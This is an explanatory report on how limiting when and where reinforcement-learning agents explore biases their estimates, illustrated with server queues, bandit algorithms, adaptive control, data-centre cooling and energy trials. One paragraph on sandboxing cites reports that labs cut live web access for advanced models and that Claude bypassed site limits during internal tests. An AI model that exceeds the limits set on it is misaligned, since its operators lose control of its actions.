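# How restricting when and where agents may explore biases what they learn

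## What it means to restrict exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. But a robot that tries an unfamiliar movement may fall over, and a web service that tries an unfamiliar setting may keep its customers waiting. The people who run such agents therefore often let them experiment only at night, only in a simulator, or only within limits that someone has judged safe. The agent's experience then comes from only some of the conditions it will later meet, and estimates that are accurate for those conditions can be badly wrong for the rest.

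At each step, the agent observes a state, which describes its situation. Steier's *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples. The agent then chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

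The value of a policy is the total reward that it brings on average. For an agent that starts in state s₀ and follows policy π for n further steps, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it in essence as

Vπ(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ) ]

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and E is the average over everything that chance decides, in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The best policy is the one with the highest value. Regret is the total reward that an agent loses compared with always taking the best action.

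An agent that knew the rewards and the probabilities could compute the best policy without trying anything. A learning agent does not know them, so it has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn about those actions. One common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the best estimate so far, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one.

### Why people limit exploration, and how

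An agent that explores at random can take a disastrous action. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents with learning systems. A bad experiment in an Atari game only loses points, but a robot helicopter can crash, and other agents may end up in states they cannot leave. The paper gives the example of an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never touch an electrical socket with a wet mop. Steier adds that regret sums losses over a long run, whereas a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while the algorithm converges.

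Restrictions come in roughly four kinds. One limits exploration by time or load (how busy the system is). For example, a web service may let its agent try new settings only in the small hours, when a bad one would hurt few customers. Another limits exploration by place, such as a simulator, a closed test track, or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment with no route to outside systems). Amodei and colleagues favoured doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but they expected some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary because simulators do not capture complex situations perfectly.

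Restriction by state lets the agent take any action as long as it stays in a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm. In the paper's example, a quadcopter far above the ground can try anything because a human or another controller has ample time to rescue it. Restriction by action rules out particular moves. A quadcopter may dive only if a controller that its engineers already trust could still pull it out. Engineers often build such limits in as a fixed override, an early form of what later work calls a safety filter. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that handwritten overrides work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

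These were proposals in 2016, but restriction by place is now standard practice for some of the most capable systems. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. The company said that access helps teach a model to browse, but also gives a capable agent with the wrong aims a chance to affect systems beyond the company's control. Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in the same month, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

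*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses distributional shift separately from safe exploration. Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training and performs badly, as a cleaning robot trained in an office might on a factory floor. Restricting exploration trades one problem for the other to some extent, because a limit that makes exploration safer also narrows the conditions in the training data and so can cause distributional shift.

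### Two server configurations

Suppose, for example, that a web service can run in either of two configurations, and requests arrive at a rate of λ per second. In the simplest queue model, with one server and random arrivals and service times, the mean response time including the wait is 1/(μ − λ) seconds, where μ is the number of requests the server can finish per second. Configuration A has μ = 100, so its mean response time is 1/(100 − λ). Configuration B has μ = 150 but adds a fixed 10 milliseconds to every request, perhaps because it has to travel to a more distant machine. Its mean response time is 0.010 + 1/(150 − λ).

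| Load λ (requests per second) | A | B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 ms | 17.7 ms | A |
| 50 | 20.0 ms | 20.0 ms | tie |
| 70 | 33.3 ms | 22.5 ms | B |
| 95 | 200 ms | 28.2 ms | B |

The load is 20 at night and 95 during the day. An agent that may experiment only at night tries both configurations, measures 12.5 ms for A and 17.7 ms for B, and learns to prefer A. That choice is correct at night, but during the day it makes customers wait about seven times as long as necessary.

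It was reasonable for the operators to insist on experimenting at night. At night (λ = 20), a wrong choice adds 5.2 ms to each request, which amounts to about six minutes of extra waiting across all customers in an hour. By day (λ = 95), a wrong choice adds 172 ms to each request, or more than sixteen hours of waiting in an hour. But daytime experiments are dangerous, and the night-time lesson is wrong, for the same reason: A's response time rises sharply as the load approaches 100. A steeper rise strengthens the case for experimenting only at night, but it also makes the night-time results a worse guide to the day.

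The effect of restricting exploration depends on whether the agent records the load. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) describes the simplest learning problem, the bandit, as a decision process with a single state, in which past actions do not change future rewards. An agent that ignores the load treats the service as a bandit. It keeps one average for A and one for B, and carries the night's averages over into the day. An agent that records the load keeps a separate entry for each configuration at each load. This is better, but after a month of nights its daytime entries are still empty, so it has to extrapolate or guess.

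### Coverage

Empty entries are the central difficulty, and the theory has a measure for them. The logging policy is the one the agent followed while the data were collected, and the target policy is the one whose performance we want to know or improve. On-policy methods learn about the policy in use, so the two are the same. Off-policy methods learn about a different policy, often the best one; *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives the widely used algorithm Q-learning as an example. In off-policy learning, the agent doesn't have to follow the target policy, but the method still needs relevant data.

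Coverage is how far the data contain the situations and actions that the target policy will meet and take. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) measures it with a ratio:

C = max over all (s, a) of p(s, a) / q(s, a)

Here p(s, a) is the share of time the target policy spends taking action a in state s, and q(s, a) is the share of the data with that state and action. A large C means the target policy often does something that is rare in the data.

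Suppose the target policy runs A at night and B by day, with half its decisions at each load. If the data are spread evenly over the four combinations of load and configuration, each has a share of 0.25, and C is 0.5/0.25 = 2. If the operators instead permit only 1% of experiments to run by day, split equally between A and B, daytime B makes up 0.005 of the data but still 0.5 of the target policy's decisions, so C is 0.5/0.005 = 100. If they permit no daytime experiments, the denominator is zero and C is infinite.

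*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021: other things being equal, a sample size proportional to C is enough to come within a given distance of the best policy. Going from C = 2 to C = 100 therefore multiplies the sample size that the theorem gives as sufficient by fifty. If C is infinite for the best policy, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the logging policy in the worst case. In the server example, the agent can still improve its nights by settling on A, but it cannot learn the right choice for the day from the data alone.

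Steier's survey states the same limit but qualifies it with "without further assumptions". An engineer who knew that A obeys the queueing formula could work out from the night-time figure of 12.5 ms that μ = 100, and so predict 200 ms at λ = 95 without any daytime trials. For B, the speed and the fixed delay are both unknown, so the engineer would need fairly precise measurements at two different night-time loads. These predictions are only as good as the formula, and nothing measured at night would show whether it still holds by day.

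### Three faults

Poor coverage can damage what an agent learns in three ways, which are easy to confuse because all three occur in the server example.

A biased estimate is wrong on average, so collecting more data of the same kind does not correct it. Whether an estimate is biased depends on the quantity being estimated. The agent's 12.5 ms is an unbiased estimate of A's response time at night, but it is far too low for the whole day. With twelve hours at each load, the average request under A takes 167 ms, because most requests arrive in the busy half.

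Biased estimates often, but not always, lead to a wrong ranking, which puts the worse option first. For example, a configuration that finishes 120 requests per second with no added delay might take 10 ms at night and 40 ms by day, while A takes 12.5 ms and 200 ms. An agent with only night-time data would greatly underestimate both daytime response times but still rank the two configurations correctly at every load. Its estimates would be good enough for choosing between them, but not for promising customers a response time.

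Restricted exploration can leave an agent with misplaced confidence. Suppose it has measured 10,000 independent requests under A at night. In this queueing model the standard error of the mean is then 0.125 ms, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 12.25 to 12.75 ms. The true daytime mean is 1,500 standard errors away. Another month of nights would narrow the interval further, since it reflects only the noise in the sample, not where the sample came from. Amodei and colleagues described the same fault in 2016 in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which did very poorly on noisy speech but were often highly confident in their errors. Researchers have since looked for ways to catch this before deployment. Steier proposes estimating coverage first and, where it is poor, reporting a range for a policy's value instead of an improved policy, and deploying nothing until more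 data arrive.

### Three deployments

Whether any of this does harm depends on where the agent's choices take effect.

If the restriction stays in force, the agent experiments and decides only at night, and the staff run B by day under a fixed rule. The agent's data then cover every situation in which it will have to decide, so A is the right choice, 12.5 ms is the right estimate, and the narrow interval is justified.

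Alternatively, the operators may lift the restriction after some months of good results at night. The agent then runs A by day as well, at a load of 95. If it still updates its estimates from its own daytime results, it will soon record response times near 200 ms and switch to B, but customers will have experienced the slow responses that the restriction had postponed. If its policy is frozen, it will keep choosing A. Good results from the restricted period are weak evidence for lifting the restriction, because they would be the same whether A or B were better by day.

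Finally, conditions may move outside the range in which the agent explored, even if nobody changes the rule. Suppose the service gains customers in another time zone, and the night-time load climbs from 20 to 70. The agent still works only at night, but A now takes 33.3 ms and B 22.5 ms. At a load of 100, A's queue would grow without end. When people decide to lift a restriction, someone can ask for a check first, but a slow rise in traffic involves no decision that would prompt one. If the agent is still experimenting, it may well notice that B is now faster than A, but its experiments now take place at a load that nobody has judged safe.

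## Exploring only at quiet times

Experimenting only at quiet times does no harm if the option that is best when the system is quiet is also best when it is busy. Wu, Guo and Liu (2018), in *Adaptive Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff for Opportunistic Bandits*, give farming as an example. Pork prices ranged from $0.46 to $1.28 a pound between 2014 and 2017, so a treatment that loses some of the herd costs a farmer nearly three times as much at the highest price as at the lowest. But the market price doesn't affect which treatment keeps more animals alive, and one farm's trials are too small to move the price. The farmer can therefore test treatments while pork is cheap and use the results when the price rises.

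Wu and colleagues call this kind of problem an opportunistic bandit. They assume that the best option never changes, that the loss from choosing a worse option rises and falls with some outside condition, and that the agent sees this condition before it chooses. They call the condition the load, even when it is a price.

Slow growth in regret depends mostly on the assumption that the best option never changes. Under that assumption, the agent only has to find the best option once, and its regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as log T. If the best option can change, the agent has to keep checking, and regret can grow in proportion to T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, log T is about 14 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

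### How AdaUCB uses the load

The 2018 paper's algorithm, AdaUCB, modifies a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound). Before each choice, UCB gives every option k a score:

score(k) = ū(k) + √( α · log t / C(k) )

Here ū(k) is the average reward from option k so far, C(k) is how many times the agent has tried it, t is the current round, and α is a constant that sets how much the agent explores. The square root is a bonus for options the agent knows little about, and it shrinks as the agent tries them more. The agent takes the option with the highest score, so it occasionally returns to a neglected option in case its poor average was bad luck.

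AdaUCB makes this bonus depend on the load. It first converts the load L into a number L̃ between 0 and 1. Loads below a lower threshold count as 0, loads above an upper threshold count as 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion. The score becomes:

score(k) = ū(k) + √( α · (1 − L̃) · log t / C(k) )

AdaUCB behaves like ordinary UCB at the lowest loads, where L̃ is 0. At the highest loads L̃ is 1, so the bonus vanishes and the agent takes the option with the best average. If the designer sets the two thresholds to the same value, the agent explores as usual below that load and not at all above it. A rule that allows experiments only at night is therefore a special case of AdaUCB.

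Wu and colleagues distinguish the nominal reward, such as the share of animals that survive, from the actual reward, such as the money those animals fetch. The actual reward is the nominal reward multiplied by the load. AdaUCB averages nominal rewards, which the model assumes do not depend on the load, so the agent can average quiet and busy rounds together.

### How much it saves

The simplest case in the paper has two options and a load that alternates between a quiet level ε0 and a busy level 1 − ε1. The rewards contain no noise, though the agent does not know them in advance, and the better option beats the worse one by Δ. Under AdaUCB, the agent tries the worse option at most about α·log T/Δ² times in T rounds. After an initial period all these trials fall in quiet rounds, where each one costs ε0·Δ. Multiplying the number of trials by their cost gives the leading term of the regret:

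AdaUCB: ε0 · α · log T / Δ

Ordinary UCB makes about as many trials but spreads them evenly over quiet and busy rounds. The average load is (1 + ε0 − ε1)/2, so Wu and colleagues put its regret at roughly:

UCB: α · (1 + ε0 − ε1) · log T / (2Δ)

With ε0 = ε1 = 0.1, the load alternates between 0.1 and 0.9. The first expression is then 0.1·α·log T/Δ and the second 0.5·α·log T/Δ, so AdaUCB's regret is a fifth of UCB's. If mistakes in quiet rounds add no regret (ε0 = 0), AdaUCB's regret stops growing, while UCB's keeps growing with log T.

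The agent can stop exploring at busy times altogether. In this example, with the thresholds at 0.1 and 1, the busy-round bonus is a third of the quiet-round bonus, so in busy rounds the agent tries the worse option only if it has tried that option fewer than about α·log t/(9Δ²) times. By then, the agent has already tried it roughly nine times that often in quiet rounds.

For random loads and rewards, the paper proves a bound of the same form but four times as large. The proof requires the busy load to be very close to 1 (above about 0.986 if ε0 is 0.1) and α to be above 16, whereas the experiments used an α of 0.51. AdaUCB still did well in those experiments. On recorded data from mobile networks, where the agent chose which operator's network to use, its regret was about a third of UCB's.

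Guo, Wang and Liu (2019) later extended the method to contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some features of each option before choosing and estimates the reward as a weighted sum of them. Their algorithm, *AdaLinUCB*, again shrinks the bonus by the factor √(1 − L̃). They proved that regret grows no faster than (log T)², with a smaller coefficient than for the same algorithm without the load factor. The proof keeps the method's central assumption that, once the agent has chosen an action, the nominal reward does not depend on the load.

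*An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (Bouacida, Pande and Liu, 2020) replayed AdaUCB on logs from three tests of page designs at the American retailer Target, each with 1.1 to 3.7 million events. AdaUCB's regret was 48% to 78% lower than UCB's when the load was a customer's spending over the previous 90 days, and 30% to 55% lower when the load was the number of visitors in a 15-minute interval.

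But these savings assume that the same design works best for big spenders and occasional visitors, which a retailer would want to check. The study gives each design a single click rate for all visitors and measures regret against the design with the highest rate. If big spenders preferred a different design, the agent would experiment mainly on occasional visitors and show the winner to the big spenders, and this measure of regret would not include the loss.

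### When the best option changes with the load

In the two-server example, configuration A is faster at night (12.5 ms against 17.7 ms) and B is faster by day (28.2 ms against 200 ms). The heavier daytime load therefore changes which configuration is better, as well as increasing the delay from choosing the worse one.

If the agent learns only at night and applies the result by day, more nights only make it more confident in A, whose lead grows from 11 standard errors after 1,000 requests on each configuration to 35 after 10,000. With twelve busy hours a day, choosing A makes customers wait about 196 extra hours per day in total, or almost 5,900 in a month. Regret grows in proportion to T instead of log T, and exploring more at night will not slow it.

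The published version of AdaUCB would do better than this because it updates its averages in every round, quiet or busy. The first days under A would add many results near 200 ms to A's average, so the agent would soon switch to B, although it would then use B at night as well.

However, this correction depends on A being so slow by day. AdaUCB could keep using a slightly slower configuration indefinitely. If the daytime load were 55 requests per second instead of 95, A would take 22.2 ms and B 20.5 ms. With equal numbers of quiet and busy rounds, A's average would settle at 17.4 ms. The agent would have tried B almost exclusively at night, when B takes 17.7 ms. A's average would therefore stay lower, and the agent would keep using A by day even though B is faster then.

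Wu and colleagues left more general relations between load and reward as an open problem. The obvious remedy is to increase the load during quiet hours. Another option is to extrapolate from quiet hours to busy ones, which the next section discusses.

### Dummy traffic

Wu and colleagues suggest exploring at quiet times in computer and mobile networks. A cell tower's settings include its transmission power, antenna angle and frequencies. Engineers design networks to handle peak load, so they want the settings that work best then. When real traffic is light, the operator can add dummy traffic until the total resembles the peak. The agent then always tests settings at the same total load, so the best settings no longer depend on how much of the traffic is real.

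The operator can also give the dummy traffic a lower priority, so that the network serves real traffic first. Even with a poor setting, the network may then handle all the real traffic. In that case experiments do almost no harm, and the result for ε0 = 0 applies.

In theory, this works for the two servers. At night, the operators add 75 dummy requests per second to the 20 real ones, and the server interrupts a dummy request whenever a real one arrives. Under A, real requests still take 12.5 ms, while dummy requests take about 250 ms. The average over all 95 is 200 ms, the same as during the day. Under B, the average is 28.2 ms. The agent learns that B is better during the day, and the dummy traffic doesn't delay any customers. The agent must average over real and dummy requests together, because the response times of the real ones alone would be the same as on any other night.

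This calculation treats all requests as interchangeable, and Wu and colleagues likewise take it for granted that the total resembles the peak. There are several ways in which it might not:

- Daytime customers may ask for a wider variety of pages, so that the server has to fetch more of them from disk.
- People reload a page that is slow, which adds load just when there is already too much.
- A dummy order cannot go through to a real payment company, so the test leaves out any delays there.
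- Low priority protects real requests only in those parts of the system that respect it, and a shared disk or memory may not.

Many problems have no useful dummy traffic. A retailer could easily generate artificial visitors to its website, but they would have no preferences between page designs, so the retailer would learn nothing from their clicks.

### Too little variation

Operators can also limit how far an agent may move a setting from its usual value. Even if small changes follow the same law as large ones, their effects may be too small to distinguish from noise.

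Suppose that the temperature in a server room falls in a straight line as fan speed rises, and that an agent estimates the slope of this line from n independent measurements. The variance of its estimate is

Var(slope) = σ² / ( n · Var(u) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Var(u) is the variance of the fan speeds that the agent tried. A range that is ten times narrower makes Var(u) a hundred times smaller, so the agent needs a hundred times as much data for the same precision.

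For example, suppose the true slope is −0.05 °C per percentage point of fan speed and σ is 1 °C. With 300 measurements spread evenly over 20 percentage points, the standard error is 0.01, and the agent can be confident that faster fans cool the room. Over 2 percentage points, the standard error is 0.1, twice the size of the slope. The agent could not tell whether faster fans cool or heat the room, and it would need 30,000 measurements to bring the standard error back down to 0.01.

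This problem is milder than that of the agent that learns only at night. The narrow range of settings makes the estimate noisy but does not bias it, so more data of the same kind help, provided the true relationship is linear. If the setting never changes, Var(u) is zero and no amount of data is enough.

Control engineers call sufficient variation persistent excitation. Let φ(t) be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, such as fan speed and water flow. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give the standard definition: φ is persistently exciting if there are a window length w and a constant c > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

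∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ c · I, with the integral running from t to t + w

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, no weighted combination of the signals may stay close to zero throughout any window. This has to hold in every window, so one burst of experiments at the start does not satisfy the definition.

Even when every signal varies, the data may not determine every parameter. In *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of sin t and −sin t. Both signals change constantly but always add up to zero, so the data determine the difference between their two parameters but not the separate values. Cao and colleagues call this condition partial persistent excitation. Their algorithm identifies which combinations of parameters the data can determine, and its estimates of those combinations converge to the true values if there is no measurement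 noise.

### Drift and bursting

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering concerned with adjusting a controller's parameters while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov emphasise that such a controller can follow its target very well without ever learning the true parameters. When the controller succeeds, the system settles down, and the data it then produces contain little information about the parameters.

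Annaswamy and Fradkov explain the danger with an example that Anderson published in 1985. A system has output y and control input u, and follows y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k), where a and b are unknown. The controller tries to hold y at 1 with the rule u(k) = −θ1·y(k) + θ2, and adjusts θ1 and θ2 as it goes. Putting the rule into the equation gives

y(k+1) = (a − b·θ1) · y(k) + b·θ2

Suppose that a is 0.5 and b is 1. The ideal parameters are then θ1 = 0.5 and θ2 = 1, which bring y to 1 in a single step. But while y stays at 1, θ1 = 1.4 and θ2 = 1.9 look just as good, because 0.5 − 1.4 + 1.9 is also 1. Data from such quiet periods show only that θ2 − θ1 should be 0.5.

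Small disturbances can therefore push the two parameters up or down together, and nothing in the calm data corrects them. Engineers call this parameter drift. The drift has no visible effect until something jolts the system. With the ideal parameters, a deviation from 1 disappears in one step. With θ1 = 1.4, the deviation changes sign at every step and keeps 90% of its size. At θ1 = 1.5 it does not shrink, and above 1.5 it grows.

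The result is a burst, a short period of large errors. Until the burst begins, the controller's record would have looked excellent. The swings during the burst supply the variation that had been missing, so the parameters move back to safer values and the system becomes calm again until the next burst.

One way to prevent this is to keep disturbing the system on purpose. Annaswamy and Fradkov report a theorem that the parameters stay bounded if this deliberate excitation is large enough compared with outside disturbances. But few operators want to disturb a system that is working well. Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name "dual control". A good controller has to probe the system to learn about it and be cautious to keep it stable, and too much of either interferes with the other.

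Another way is to stop learning when there is nothing to learn from. Engineers have long used a dead zone, which suspends adaptation while the error is small. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, point out that a dead zone suits vibrations badly because it reacts to the error at each instant. A vibrating beam passes through its resting position many times a second, however violently it shakes. They propose to freeze the parameters once a running average of the vibration's size falls below a threshold. If z is the measured vibration, the average is

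r(k) = √( γ · r(k−1)² + (1 − γ) · z(k−1)² )

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the controller forgets old measurements. As the rule stands, learning resumes if r rises above the threshold again.

Paredes Salazar and Goel tested this on a half-metre aluminium beam clamped at one end. One shaker made the beam vibrate at 20 Hz, a second shaker, driven by the controller, counteracted the vibration, and a laser measured the movement of the tip. The threshold was 0.05 mm. When the controller kept adapting after it had suppressed the vibration, its parameters drifted and the vibration grew again. With the freeze, the parameters didn't change and the vibration stayed suppressed.

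A simulation gave the same result, even though Paredes Salazar and Goel had added noise and reduced the damping to make drift likely. The evidence so far comes from one type of beam and one frequency, and there is no proof that the method works more generally. Freezing preserves parameters that work against a 20 Hz disturbance, but it adds no knowledge, and those parameters may not work against other disturbances.

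### Google's data centre

How much variation an agent needs depends on what it has to learn. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that controlled the cooling of a server floor in a large Google data centre. The floor had many dozens of cooling units, each with a fan and a water valve. For three hours, the agent changed every fan speed and valve opening by a small random amount every 30 seconds, within a range that past records suggested was safe. It then fitted a linear model of how temperature and air pressure respond, and used it to find settings that were cheap to run and kept both near their targets.

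Lazic and colleagues compared this model with two others. They trained one on a week of logs from the existing controllers, which was 56 times as much data. They trained the other on three hours in which the agent always took the action that looked best so far. Each model then ran the cooling for about a day.

| Training data | Amount | Cost of power and water |
|---|---|---|
| Small random changes | 3 hours | 110.2 |
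| Logs of the existing controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| Actions that looked best so far | 3 hours | 140.4 |

These costs cover only the times when temperature and pressure were close to target. Over all times, the first two models cost almost the same (115.9 and 116.6), but the one trained on logs missed its targets more often. Conditions also differed between the days, and the third model ran with somewhat warmer cooling water. Still, the model trained on random changes had the lowest cost in all four combinations of cooler or warmer water and lower or higher server load.

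The logs were a poor source because the existing controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed number of degrees above the temperature of the incoming water. The two temperatures rose and fell together, so a model could predict one from the other without learning what the fans and valves do. This looks like the partial excitation that Cao and colleagues later described. The third model's data covered a wider range of settings than the logs did, but that model was still the most expensive. This suggests that a wide range does not help much unless the agent varies the settings independently of everything else.

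Once the agent was in control, Lazic and colleagues also updated its model only with observations that the model had predicted badly. Otherwise, data from long periods of steady running would have outweighed data from the three hours of experiments.

### Opower's energy trials

Large and careful experiments can also mislead. The American company Opower works with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and offer energy-saving tips. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials of the programme at 58 suppliers, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, asked how well the first ten trials predicted the results of the other 101.

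The first ten trials included 508,000 households in different parts of the country, and Allcott had enough information about them to adjust for many differences between sites. The predictions still overstated savings by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of electricity use. This was a substantial part of the whole effect, since the press had been reporting savings of around 2%. Allcott calculated that in a national programme the error would correspond to electricity worth $560 million to $920 million.

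The early sites differed from the later ones in ways that affected the result. Suppliers often began with the households that used the most electricity, and these households had more to save. Places with richer, more environmentally minded residents adopted the programme sooner, and people there responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned suppliers tended to wait until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers responded less.

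Allcott does not consider this a mistake by the suppliers. It makes sense to begin where a programme is likely to do the most good, just as it makes sense to experiment on servers at night. Allcott also found that randomised trials at other sites still predicted a site's results better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself did. But even with data from all 111 trials, Allcott thought an unbiased prediction for the whole country might not be possible.

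### Why one worked and the other did not

Neither the amount of data nor the variety of conditions explains the difference. Opower's early trials covered half a million homes across the United States, while Google's agent explored one server floor for three hours.

A more important difference is where the results were used. Google's agent applied its model on the same floor it had learned from, in similar conditions, and corrected its settings every 30 seconds. Policymakers used Opower's early results to make decisions about places that had not yet taken part.

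Allcott states two conditions for applying a sample's result elsewhere. The first is that every kind of case in the new place had some chance of being in the sample, which is close to what this report calls coverage. The second is that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, being in the sample is unrelated to the size of the effect. Opower's early trials violated the second condition because sites joined early for reasons related to how well the letters worked there. Randomisation made each trial a fair test of the letters at its own site, but the sites themselves were not chosen at random.

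The agent that experiments only at night violates the first condition, however fairly it compares A and B at that time. Google's agent would have a similar problem if server-floor conditions moved well outside those of its three hours of exploration. Lazic and colleagues noted that rare outside conditions might require further experiments, but they did not study this.

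## Covariate shift between quiet training and busy deployment

An agent that has explored only in quiet hours may later have to choose actions in busy ones. It then meets inputs in different proportions from those in its data, and some of them may be entirely new. Statisticians call a change in the proportions covariate shift, a covariate being any recorded input that helps to predict an outcome. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, give the usual definition, which has two parts. With x for the input and y for the outcome,

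p_train(x) ≠ p_deploy(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_deploy(y | x)

Under covariate shift, inputs occur with different frequencies, but each input still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. In the two-server example, x is the load and y is the response time. If a server's response time depends only on the load, not the hour, then going from mostly quiet data to a whole day's traffic is covariate shift. If a software update slows configuration A from 12.5 to 15 ms at a load of 20, the relation between load and response time has changed, and the old measurements are wrong even for the loads they cover.

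Which of these has happened depends partly on what the agent records. If it records only the configuration as input, then in its data A takes 12.5 ms and then suddenly 200 ms, so the relation between input and outcome seems to have changed. If it also records the load, the same event is covariate shift.

A separate problem is missing support, which occurs when some deployment inputs never appear in training. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. The agent that measures only at night has both problems, because the law that governs response times at λ = 95 has not changed, but the training data contain no measurements at that value.

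### Importance weights

If the training data contain the right inputs in the wrong proportions, weights can correct them. Let L(x) be a model's average error on input x. Its average error in deployment is

Σ p_deploy(x) · L(x) = Σ p_train(x) · [ p_deploy(x) / p_train(x) ] · L(x)

where both sums run over all inputs. The right-hand side is an average over the training data in which each data point counts p_deploy(x)/p_train(x) times. This ratio is the importance weight. An input that is ten times as common in deployment as in training gets a weight of 10.

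The equation requires L(x) to be the same in training and deployment, which is true only if the relation between input and outcome has not changed. It also requires p_train(x) to be above zero wherever p_deploy(x) is. Otherwise the weight's denominator is zero, and the training data has no points at x to reweight.

With missing support, the weighted average can still be computed, but it is too low. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proved this for any measure of error that is always positive. Suppose the deployed service will log one response time per minute under A, half of them at λ = 20 and half at λ = 95, but the training data come only from λ = 20. Each training measurement gets a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the weighted average is 6.25 ms, while the true average is 106.25 ms. The weights average 0.5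 instead of 1, which is a sign that half of the deployment is missing from the data. But programs often rescale weights to average 1, which removes that sign.

Whether missing support ruins a model depends on the labels in the missing region. Fang and colleagues tested a classifier on points from four squares in a two-by-two grid, with nearly all the training data in the two left-hand squares. Weighting worked very well when the labels on the right matched those on the left, but the classifier did no better than guessing when they were reversed, even though the training data from the left were the same in both cases. The paper's remedy is to collect a few labelled examples from the missing region and add them directly to the training data.

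### Extending the night-time results to the day

Without daytime data, the agent can only extrapolate. Suppose that the night-time load varies between 10 and 30 requests per second, and that the agent knows each server's mean response time at both of these loads exactly. For A they are 11.1 and 14.3 ms, and for B 17.1 and 18.3 ms. The agent draws a straight line through each pair:

| Load λ | A, true | A, line | B, true | B, line |
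|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 ms | 12.7 ms | 17.7 ms | 17.7 ms |
| 50 | 20.0 ms | 17.5 ms | 20.0 ms | 19.5 ms |
| 70 | 33.3 ms | 20.6 ms | 22.5 ms | 20.7 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms | 24.6 ms | 28.2 ms | 22.2 ms |

At λ = 95, B is still ahead on the lines, so an agent that follows them would choose correctly at the peak. But the predicted advantage is only 2.4 ms, while the real one is 172 ms. An operator might well decide that 2.4 ms does not justify sending traffic to a more distant machine.

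The switching point is also too high. The lines cross near λ = 71, but B is actually faster from λ = 50 onwards. At λ = 70, the agent would still choose A, making each request wait almost 11 ms longer than necessary.

An engineer who checked the lines at night would see little error, because at λ = 20 they are within 0.2 ms of the true response times. A more flexible curve helps only a little. A parabola through A's exact response times at λ = 10, 20 and 30 predicts 36 ms at λ = 95.

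A known queueing formula would add what the night-time data lack, which is the shape of the curve at high load. For A, a single night-time figure is then enough to predict the 200 ms. For B, the agent needs both figures to find the speed μ and the fixed delay d:

d + 1/(μ − 10) = 17.14 ms and d + 1/(μ − 30) = 18.33 ms

Subtracting one equation from the other removes d and gives (μ − 10)(μ − 30) = 16,800, so μ is 150 and d is 10 ms. The prediction for λ = 95 is then 28.2 ms, which is correct.

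Even the right formula magnifies measurement errors, though. If the agent's figure for A at λ = 10 is off by 0.1 ms, the prediction for λ = 95 becomes 172 or 238 ms, depending on the direction of the error. Either prediction is still accurate enough for the agent to choose B.

### When weights make a difference

Now suppose the operators allow 1% of measurements to be taken at λ = 95, with the rest split evenly between loads of 10 and 30. In deployment, half the measurements will come from λ = 95 and a quarter from each of the lower loads. The busy measurements therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the quiet ones a weight of about 0.5.

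A straight line fitted to A by ordinary least squares predicts 89 ms at λ = 95. Refitting it with the weights raises that prediction to 197 ms, which is almost right. But the weighted line is worse at low loads, and at λ = 10 it predicts an impossible −8 ms. No straight line fits A's curve everywhere, and the weights determine where the fit is poor.

A parabola can pass through A's average at all three loads. Because this leaves no error at any load, the fitted parabola is the same whatever the weights.

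Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) proved a general version of this. The ratio p_deploy(x)/p_train(x) is the best weight in large samples when the model cannot represent the true relation, while equal weights are best when it can. With moderate amounts of data, the best weighting is somewhere between the two.

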